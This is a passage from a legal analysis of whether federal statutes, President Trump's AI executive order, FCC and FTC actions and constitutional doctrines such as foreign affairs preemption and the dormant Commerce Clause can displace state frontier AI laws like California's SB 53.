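All three kinds of preemption require a valid federal law. The Supreme Court considered this requirement in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum Corp.* (1988). Congress had given the President control over oil allocation and prices in 1973, and that power expired in 1981. Five years later, Puerto Rico taxed refiners, barred wholesalers from passing the tax on and capped their profit margins. The oil companies argued that by ending federal controls, Congress had chosen a free market that no state or territory could disturb.

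Every Justice who took part rejected this argument. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could require a free market, but said it would have to do so in a statute. Statements by legislators who had hoped for a free market were not enough, because "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". The federal government had supported Puerto Rico, and a heading in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* stated that only an operative federal statute can preempt state law.

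Later cases have applied the same rule to other substitutes for a statute. Gorsuch's lead opinion in the Supreme Court's *Va. Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* rejected appeals to "some brooding federal interest", though only two other Justices joined it. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, a majority held that federal officers' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law. Six Justices restated the rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* in April 2026. The White House's opposition to state AI laws therefore does not displace them, and neither would a senator's speech opposing any regulation of the industry.

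#### When a decision not to regulate matters

A federal agency's decision not to regulate a danger does not necessarily displace state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker under Illinois law because the propeller had no guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to, partly because no single design suited every boat. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. The Coast Guard had not decided that boats should go without guards, so a state duty to install them did not conflict with federal policy.

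A gap in federal law can preempt state law when Congress left it on purpose as part of a larger scheme. The Court in *ISLA* described this as "inaction joined with action", and *Arizona* is an example. Arizona had made it a crime for an unauthorised immigrant to seek work, punishable by up to six months in jail. When Congress had earlier set detailed penalties for employers, it had debated and rejected criminal penalties for the workers. The Court concluded that Arizona's law upset the balance Congress had struck.

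These cases help predict how future federal legislation might affect state AI law. Suppose Congress gave CAISI, the federal testing office, a founding statute that provided only for voluntary testing and did not mention state law. A developer might argue that Congress had chosen voluntary testing over compulsory duties, but the statute would not regulate any company, and the case would resemble *Sprietsma*. Now suppose Congress required a federal review before release, set penalties, and voted down a shutdown requirement because it might harm defence work. A state law requiring a shutdown mechanism would be much more vulnerable to preemption, because the developer could point to a choice Congress had made within a working federal scheme.

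### Four federal statutes that might apply

**The Federal Trade Commission Act** bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The state frontier laws require developers to publish information and forbid them to mislead people about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes the required information truthfully complies with both. All fifty states have consumer protection statutes, which could hardly have survived if the federal Act occupied the field. A state law could conflict with the Act if it forced a company to make a false statement.

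Critics of Colorado's original AI Act made roughly that claim, arguing that rules against discriminatory outcomes push models to give inaccurate answers. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a paper for the research group LawAI, that the theory was new as far as he knew. Even if it works against Colorado's act, it does not fit the frontier laws, which do not regulate whether a model's ordinary answers are fair.

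**The Communications Act** gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authority over telephone, radio and related services. Bullock argues that, under existing precedents, AI systems fall outside both of the Act's relevant categories, "telecommunications services" and "information services". Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, also concluded that the FCC was very unlikely to succeed in using the Act to preempt state AI laws. A developer's risk assessments do not become a communications service because it delivers its model over the internet.

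Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of material that someone else provides, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state law. SB 53 and its counterparts regulate a developer's own safety documents and incident reports and do not impose liability for other people's posts, so Section 230 gives developers no obvious defence.

**Export controls** are more closely related to frontier AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The state laws do not require developers to publish weights or send them abroad. California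 also lets developers redact published documents where federal law requires it.

The Illinois audit could complicate compliance with federal export rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If an auditor's staff included foreign nationals and the documents contained controlled technology, the developer might need a federal licence before those staff could read the documents. The developer could also ask the auditor to assign other people. Either step would be an extra burden, but it would not make compliance with both laws impossible.

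**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 gives the President power over private industry for national defence, including power to make companies put government orders first. Section 705 also lets the government collect information, and the Commerce Department under President Biden tried to use it to require reports from frontier developers, as Bullock notes. Such a federal rule would not by itself conflict with a state reporting rule, since a company can send both reports. The state rule would be at risk of preemption if the federal rule made the same information confidential and barred companies from disclosing it to states.

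An order to supply the military could conflict much more sharply with state law. If the President validly ordered a developer under the Act to keep a model running for the armed forces, and California ordered the developer to shut it down, the company could not obey both orders, so the federal one would prevail. Section 707 of the Act also protects companies from damages and penalties that result from obeying such an order. This defence would cover only the acts that the order required, so it would not excuse the company from publishing a safety framework.

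### The claim that frontier AI belongs to the federal government alone

Some opponents of state regulation argue that the Constitution already excludes the states, whatever Congress has or hasn't enacted. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, put this case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Frazier is a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, and he developed the same argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. It runs as follows:

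1. The Constitution makes the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability.
2. Frontier AI is such a matter, because it threatens national security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build.
3. When Congress fails to act on a national matter, its failure does not permit the states to act.
4. A company trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules on training affect people elsewhere who have no vote there.
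5. Only the federal government may therefore regulate the development of frontier models, while states may regulate how people use them locally.

The claim about economic and political stability is hard to find in the Constitution. Article I forbids states outright to coin money or make treaties, among other things, but it does not forbid them to develop rules for dangerous technology. Frazier draws on *The Federalist*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton and others defended the Constitution. But in No. 32 Hamilton wrote that the states would keep their powers except where the Constitution gave a power exclusively to the union, forbade it to the states, or gave the union a power that could not coexist with a similar state power. Frazier also names contagions as emergencies that called for national power, but in *Gibbons v. Ogden* the Supreme Court counted the power to pass quarantine and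 health laws among those the states had kept.

His point about national security describes AI much better than it describes the limits on state power. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens the whole country, but states punish terrorism, regulate laboratories and inspect chemical plants. A national danger gives Congress good reason to legislate. Fu and Phillips-Robins treat it as a reason for a federal statute, and they name national security as one obvious place for Congress to start on AI.

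*Hencely* is the most direct recent test of whether national security interests displace state law. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for the military contractor Fluor detonated a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision, and an injured soldier sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. An appeals court held that federal interests in combat barred the suit. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling, 6 to 3, and sent the case back. It held that the war powers of Congress and the President do not by themselves bar every state claim connected with war. If state law can apply to a contractor on a foreign battlefield, it is hard to see how AI's importance to security could alone exempt a developer in San Francisco.

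A supporter of Frazier's view could answer that Fluor had broken the military's instructions, so the suit upheld federal policy instead of frustrating it. That does limit the case, but it helps a developer only if it can name a federal instruction that state law would frustrate, and then the argument is ordinary conflict preemption.

The claim about congressional inaction directly conflicts with *ISLA*. Frazier's testimony supports the claim with founding-era writings and legal scholarship, but cites no decision in which a court displaced a state safety law merely because the subject was national and Congress had been silent. The rule would also be odd, because if Congress stayed deadlocked, nobody could regulate the most dangerous models, and the case for leaving them unregulated would grow stronger as they became more dangerous.

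A state law that affects people in other states raises a serious problem, which courts handle mainly through limits on state burdens on interstate commerce. Frazier also relies on the "equal sovereignty" of the states. The modern case he cites for it, *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), concerned a federal statute that treated some states differently from others, so it is of little use against a state law that treats all developers alike. His complaint about consent is politically stronger, because Texans can't vote out California's legislators. But they elect members of Congress, who can override California's laws.

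Congress has the power to regulate model development, and Frazier's reasons for using that power do not depend on these constitutional claims. If courts enforced the argument as a rule without a statute, they would contradict the cases on preemption and would need support from the law of foreign affairs.

### Foreign affairs preemption

Courts have occasionally struck down state laws for interfering with foreign relations even though no federal statute conflicted with them. This doctrine, called foreign affairs preemption, is the main exception to the rule that preemption must rest on a statute, treaty or constitutional text. The clearest example is *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). Oregon did not let people abroad inherit property there unless their governments allowed them to keep it and gave Americans similar rights. In applying this law, state judges assessed how communist governments behaved.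 The Supreme Court held that the state had intruded into foreign affairs, although the Justice Department had told the Court that the law caused no serious difficulty.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more relevant to SB 53 because it concerned a disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors with unpaid claims, California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Clinton meanwhile made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through voluntary bodies. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the state's compulsory disclosure undercut the President's approach.

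The majority did not settle how far *Zschernig* reaches. It suggested that a state's law might be preempted without any conflict if the state had no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility. If the state was acting within its traditional responsibilities, its law would be preempted only if the conflict with foreign policy was clear or substantial enough. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the broader approach. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that extended the deadline for insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide, even though the law did not conflict with any treaty or executive agreement.

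The frontier laws look quite different from these statutes. They address the safety of companies doing business in the state, a traditional state concern, and their effects abroad are indirect. They do not judge foreign governments, compensate people for foreign wrongs or treat foreign developers differently. An opponent could reply that losing control of a powerful model would be an international event, but so would an accident at a laboratory or port, and courts have not treated that as a reason to end state safety rules.

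The analysis could change if the President agreed with another government to exchange reports of dangerous AI incidents confidentially, and a state then required developers to publish the same details. *Garamendi* would give a developer a good argument against the publication requirement, but that argument would not automatically extend to requirements for frameworks, audits or confidential reports to state officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described the President's power to displace state law through such agreements as narrow and tied to a long practice of settling claims with foreign governments. Applying that power to an AI agreement without support from Congress would mean extending it beyond that practice.

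### State rules for models that federal agencies use

A state law that validly governs a developer's dealings with ordinary customers may still be invalid when the customer is the federal government. The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the United States directly or discriminating against it or those it deals with. The doctrine dates to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court barred Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States. Unlike ordinary preemption, the doctrine does not require a conflict with a particular federal statute, although Congress may consent to state regulation.

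In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law because it discriminated against the federal government. The law made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to get compensation for illness, at the federal government's expense, but set no such rule for employers of state and private workers. The Court did not accept that Hanford's special dangers justified singling out the government. A state that required shutdown mechanisms only in models sold to federal agencies would almost certainly lose for the same reason.

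Federal contractors get much less protection from state law than federal agencies do. In *Hencely*, the Court confirmed that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court upheld state rules that required companies supplying liquor to military bases to report their shipments each month and label the bottles, even though the rules could raise the military's costs. A general duty to publish a safety framework should therefore apply to a developer that sells to the Pentagon.

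A state can't take control of a federal operation by regulating a contractor. California banned privately run detention centres, on which the federal immigration agency relied heavily in the state. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the ban was probably unconstitutional, even though it formally regulated the companies, because it would have forced the agency to change how it detained people and given California a veto over its choices.

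The shutdown mechanism that California's experts recommended in November would raise different problems depending on who had to do what:

- **An order to the agency.** If a federal agency runs a model on its own servers, the state cannot order it to install a shutdown mechanism or switch the model off. That is direct regulation of the United States.
- **A duty on the developer.** A state could probably require a mechanism in every frontier model that a company sells, including copies sold to agencies, if the agency remained free to decide when to use it. The rule would resemble North Dakota's labels.
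- **An emergency order to the developer.** If an agency reaches the model through the developer's servers, an order to cut off every user would also stop federal work. The developer could rely on *GEO Group* to resist the order as it applied to the agency, while the state could still seek to stop private use.

A federal contract could also displace the general duty. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a dead Marine pilot argued that his helicopter's escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military had ordered one that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A developer would have a similar defence if the Pentagon had specified a model that nobody outside the armed forces could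 disable. If the contract set only performance targets and had no shutdown terms, the developer could normally meet both the contract and the state duty.

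## Whether the President or an agency can displace state law without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In its opening section, he argues that fifty separate sets of rules burden companies, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws until it does.

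| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5 | Commerce Department and other agencies | Tie some federal grants to states' AI laws | 11 March 2026 for broadband grants |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies the laws |
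| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deception | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation | None |

The order assigns all of these tasks to federal officials. It does not command any state to do anything or exempt any developer from state law, and section 9 requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". A developer that California sued under SB 53 could not cite the order as a defense.

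Wording the order more strongly would not have given the President more power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The Court applied similar reasoning to a presidential instruction to states in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican nationals, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state.

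Section 8 protects state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and state rules on the states' own use of AI, but only from the legislative recommendation. The task force may still challenge a child safety law, and the Commerce Department may still list one.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026. Under the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to staff, she or a designee chairs it, and its members come from the department's senior offices and Civil Division. The task force can sue on the grounds named in the order: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

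The order tells the task force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the President's AI policy, but a judge cannot strike down a law for that reason. The government must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. The Justice Department could already bring such cases, and *Arizona v. United States*, the immigration case, began as one. The order therefore changed the department's priorities much more than its powers. That change can still matter to a state, because the state must pay to defend its law if sued, and a judge may suspend the law during the case.

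In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original AI Act. Its complaint alleged that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The complaint did not rest on preemption. Colorado replaced the act before the court ruled. In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force would obtain a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

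The task force no longer exists as a separate body. Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, created a Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October 2026, and it took over the first group's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The first group's "sole responsibility" was challenging state laws, while the new one also coordinates criminal cases against foreign agents, fraudsters and others who misuse AI. It could still bring cases against states, because its duties include coordinating civil suits that the department starts, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

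### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 told the Secretary of Commerce to identify state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy and those that the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could cover SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, if the department thought their disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment.

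Listing a state law would not suspend it, so a developer that stopped complying because the law was listed could still face penalties. The list does give the Justice Department suggested targets, affect some grants and trigger a deadline for the FCC. It can also include an argument that a law is unconstitutional, which a company could repeat in court, but the argument would carry only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

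It is unclear whether the department published the list, which was due by 11 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the administration's moves against state AI laws does not mention it. This is weak evidence that the list had not been published by then, since publication would have been a significant step in the dispute.

### When an agency can preempt state law

A federal agency can displace state law if Congress has given it power over the subject and it uses that power to make a binding rule. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Federal Communications Commission had set technical standards for cable television signals and banned cities from imposing stricter ones. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban because Congress had authorised the agency to set such standards and had accepted its earlier practice of overriding local standards.

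In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not make state regulators use its method for writing off the cost of telephone equipment when they set prices for local calls. The FCC argued that the states' slower write-offs would frustrate its plan for a competitive industry, but the Communications Act reserved local service to the states. The Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, and that it cannot create power by pointing to the importance of its policy.

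An agency might instead try to leave an industry unregulated and forbid states to regulate it. The FCC tried this with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2018 it reclassified broadband, which gave up its main power to impose net neutrality rules, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules. The FCC could not point to any grant of power to regulate broadband in this way, so it had no basis for a blanket ban on state rules.

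The court left open whether a particular state law might still conflict with the repeal. Internet providers raised that argument against California's net neutrality law in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), and the appeals court that covers California unanimously rejected it. Because the FCC had given up the relevant authority, its preference for light regulation could not displace California's stricter rules. The two courts thus rejected preemption by an agency's express order and by implied conflict with its policy for the same reason. A federal judge in California hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to follow *ACA Connects*.

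Congress can make an exception by letting an agency override state rules in an area the agency does not otherwise regulate, but the agency must be able to show where Congress did so. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have decided for themselves what a statute authorises and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one.

### The FCC proceeding

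Section 6 is the provision of the order that comes closest to the core of the state frontier laws. It directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid standard could displace state duties to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, if Congress had given the FCC power over the subject.

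The FCC would have difficulty finding the power to preempt state AI laws. As Bullock argued, AI models do not fit either of the Communications Act's relevant categories. The agency could try section 253 of that Act, which lets it preempt state requirements that prevent a company from providing telecommunications services. Section 253 could apply if, for example, a state banned AI software that a telephone company needed to run its network. It would be a strained basis for attacking SB 53, because requiring companies that train very large models to publish documents and report incidents does not stop anyone from offering telephone service.

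Establishing FCC authority over model developers could also work against an administration that wants minimal regulation. A court that accepted the agency's power to set a light disclosure standard might have accepted its power to set a heavy one, which a later FCC could use. The administration would then have helped create a federal AI regulator without a vote in Congress.

The order gives the FCC 90 days from when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the FCC has no deadline until then. Broadband Breakfast's November review does not mention an FCC proceeding under the order either, and it is also unclear whether one has begun. The FCC had shown interest in the subject earlier. In its footnotes, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites replies that EPIC and a group of state attorneys general filed in December 2025 in an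 FCC proceeding about barriers to wired networks. EPIC describes that proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. It cannot be the proceeding that section 6 requires, because it had already reached the reply stage when those filings were made, within a week of the order.

If the FCC opens the proceeding, state law will stay as it is while the agency takes comments. Only a final rule could displace it, and states could challenge that rule in court.

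### The FTC's theory of compelled deception

Section 7 gave the FTC chairman the narrower task of explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The agency missed the March deadline and released a proposal on 1 July 2026.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have promised customers, openly or by implication, systems that aim for the best answer the technology allows. In the agency's view, a company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal therefore deceives its customers, even if it does so to comply with state law. If a state law requires such steering, it requires what the FTC Act forbids, and the federal Act prevails.

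Suppose an employer asks a model to rank job applicants by how much they are likely to sell. The developer worries that a state will hold it liable if the rankings disadvantage one racial group, so it adjusts the model to even out the results across groups and doesn't tell the employer. The employer thinks the rankings are the model's best prediction. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer, and its fear of state liability is no defence.

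The FTC's main example is Colorado. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency objects that even the state's revised law may make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. The FTC does not consider hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, deceptive in themselves, though a company could deceive people about how often they occur. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency also does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

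#### The problem of disclosure

The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing what its model aims to do. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. This exception badly weakens the argument for preemption. In the example, the developer could adjust the rankings and tell the employer that it had done so. It would then comply with both the state law and the FTC Act, so there would be no impossibility. The two laws would conflict only if the state law forbade the disclosure or required the company to say something false.

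The FTC could fall back on the obstacle test. Arnold & Porter suggest it might argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because developers will struggle to explain every adjustment fully. Some adjustments probably are hard to explain, but the FTC Act's purpose here is to stop companies from misleading people, and the agency can pursue companies that fail to disclose their adjustments while leaving the state law in place. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) finds that the FTC did not meaningfully argue for implied preemption.

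The first step of the theory can also be challenged. In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) points out that the FTC's 1983 statement on deception requires it to find that a company made a particular claim. The proposal instead attributes one general promise to a whole industry. A company that advertises its model as cautious or family-friendly has not obviously promised the same thing as one that advertises it as unfiltered. Deception would also be hard to prove because models give different answers to the same question and the FTC has no test for telling an honest error from deliberate steering, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

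#### Why a final statement would not bind courts or states

The FTC had not finalised the policy statement by late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast still described it as proposed. Finalising it would change little for the states. The law firm note *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (BCLP, 2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls the FTC's request for public comment curious.

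*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows how courts treat an agency's opinion about preemption. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and she won a state lawsuit over its inadequate warning. Wyeth relied partly on the introduction to a 2006 federal drug-labelling rule, in which the Food and Drug Administration had said that lawsuits like hers interfered with its work. The Supreme Court gave that statement no weight because the agency had reversed its long-standing position without letting states or the public comment, and because its new view did not fit what Congress had intended. The Court does not defer to an agency's conclusion that federal law preempts state law, but it may give some weight to the agency's explanation of how a state law affects a federal programme, depending on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

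The FTC avoided one of the drug agency's mistakes by asking for comments. It would still have to persuade a judge that state AI laws compel deception, and its discussion of disclosure makes that harder.

The FTC can also make binding rules against deceptive practices, through a slower procedure that Congress set out in 1975. Among other things, the agency must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and hold an informal hearing. In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), an appeals court upheld a rule against certain harsh terms in consumer loans, although many states allowed them. Five years later, in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC*, the same court struck down a rule that declared some state restrictions on optometrists unfair. It held that Congress had not clearly given the FTC power over states acting as sovereigns. So even a full FTC rule could probably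 regulate only what AI companies do, and it would displace a state law only where the two truly conflicted.

#### EPIC's reply

EPIC makes three arguments in its comments. The first is that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that it has repeatedly declined to do so. This is right about the policy statement, but it does not fully answer the FTC's claim that the FTC Act, which Congress passed long ago, already displaces some state laws. That claim has to be rejected on its merits, and the point about disclosure suggests it should be.

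Second, EPIC argues that obeying a state law cannot be deceptive because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law. That is true of laws people know about, but it is less convincing for a user in Texas who doesn't know that a Colorado statute has affected an answer. In that case, the FTC's preference for disclosure makes sense.

EPIC's third argument is that discrimination by AI can itself be an unfair practice under the FTC Act. It cites the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The FTC faulted the company for failing to test how accurate the system's matches were. Better accuracy would have reduced the harm, so the case undermines the assumption that preventing discrimination makes a system less truthful. In other cases the two aims may conflict, and a court would then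 have to look at what the particular state law required.

#### Safety frameworks and incident reports

The FTC's theory does not apply to the disclosure duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which do not change a model's answers. If anything, these duties help the FTC by giving it written commitments to compare with the company's conduct. Arnold & Porter similarly notes that state rules on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

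The closest case would involve a safeguard in a framework. Suppose a developer promises that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. If the model refuses a request, the user can see the refusal, and the company has published its policy. But if the developer secretly makes the model give subtly wrong instructions, the FTC might regard that as hidden steering, although it would be an odd case for a consumer protection agency to bring. Even then, it would not justify preempting the state law, which does not require false answers and lets the developer refuse openly. A future state law that ordered models to secretly give false answers would be much more vulnerable to preemption.

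### Pressure on a state legislature

The White House has also tried to stop a state bill before it passed. In February 2026 it sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a memo against HB 286, the frontier AI bill that later failed there. The memo may have helped defeat the bill, since Republicans control Utah's legislature and had reason to want the President's goodwill. But EPIC estimates that more than 80% of state AI bills fail, so HB 286 might have failed anyway.

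The memo had no legal force. If Utah had enacted HB 286 the next day, its courts would have had to apply it like any other statute. Even Congress could not have ordered Utah's legislators to vote it down. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures which laws to pass.

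In June 2026, six months after the executive order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the President's warning.

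## The limit on state burdens on interstate commerce

A court can strike down a state AI law for burdening trade between states even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Courts have inferred this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It responds to the trade barriers states imposed before the Constitution, when Connecticut charged duties on goods from other states and Virginia taxed ships that came from them.

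Unlike preemption, the doctrine applies even without a federal statute, and Congress can lift it. In *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers paid, because Congress had consented to such taxes. A federal statute that clearly permitted state laws on frontier AI would therefore end any challenge to them on this ground.

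### The three tests

Courts are strictest with laws that favour a state's own businesses. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship to customers on easier terms than out-of-state wineries. An AI law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would probably fail too, as Bullock notes. The three frontier laws contain no such exemption. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so SB 53 burdens that state's own industry at least as much as any other state's.

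Courts also ask whether a state is controlling conduct wholly outside its borders (extraterritoriality). In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer suppliers affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states, because the law limited what they could charge in those states. The problem remains even if a company is based in the state. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for California held that the state could not demand a royalty on art sold elsewhere just because the seller lived in California.

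A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test that the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant that the grower did not need. The state gained little beyond a better reputation for its growers. The Court held that a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Because the excess must be clear, a law whose burden only slightly outweighs its benefits should survive.

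### How the Justices divided in *Ross*

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if farmers kept the breeding pigs in stalls too small for them to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but said that complying would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2%. The Justices divided differently on each question:

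| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can courts weigh this law's economic costs against its moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Had the farm groups plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
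| Should their *Pike* claim go back to the lower court? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The farm groups lost, 5 to 4, even though five Justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. They lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepted that the burden was substantial, thought no judge could compare a cost in dollars with voters' moral objection to cruelty.

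Five Justices agreed that courts have mostly used *Pike* to expose hidden discrimination or protect interstate transport. Writing for them, Justice Neil Gorsuch said the transport cases did not apply because "pigs are not trucks or trains." Six Justices still thought a challenger can use *Pike* outside those two areas.

The passage in *Ross* that matters most for AI had only four votes. Gorsuch reasoned that farmers could change all their barns, keep the pork for California separate, or leave the California market. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Arnold & Porter memo for the American Innovators Network, an industry group, applies *Ross* to AI and treats this reasoning as the majority's. So does *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy's essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.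 Lower courts still have reason to follow Gorsuch's reasoning, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who disagreed with it, described it as controlling on the *Pike* claim.

The division could help someone who challenges a frontier law. States defend these laws mainly as a way to prevent deaths and property damage, and courts have often weighed such benefits against burdens on commerce in cases about trucks and trains. Barrett might therefore be willing to do the weighing she thought impossible in *Ross*. A developer's suit could then get further than the farm groups' did, but it would still have to prove the burden was clearly excessive.

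### Appeals court rulings since *Ross*

In 2024, two appeals courts rejected challenges to nondiscriminatory laws. In *Iowa Pork Producers v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, affirmed the dismissal of a second suit against the pork law. In *New Jersey Staffing Alliance v. Fais*, the Third Circuit refused to block New Jersey's rules on the treatment of temporary workers.

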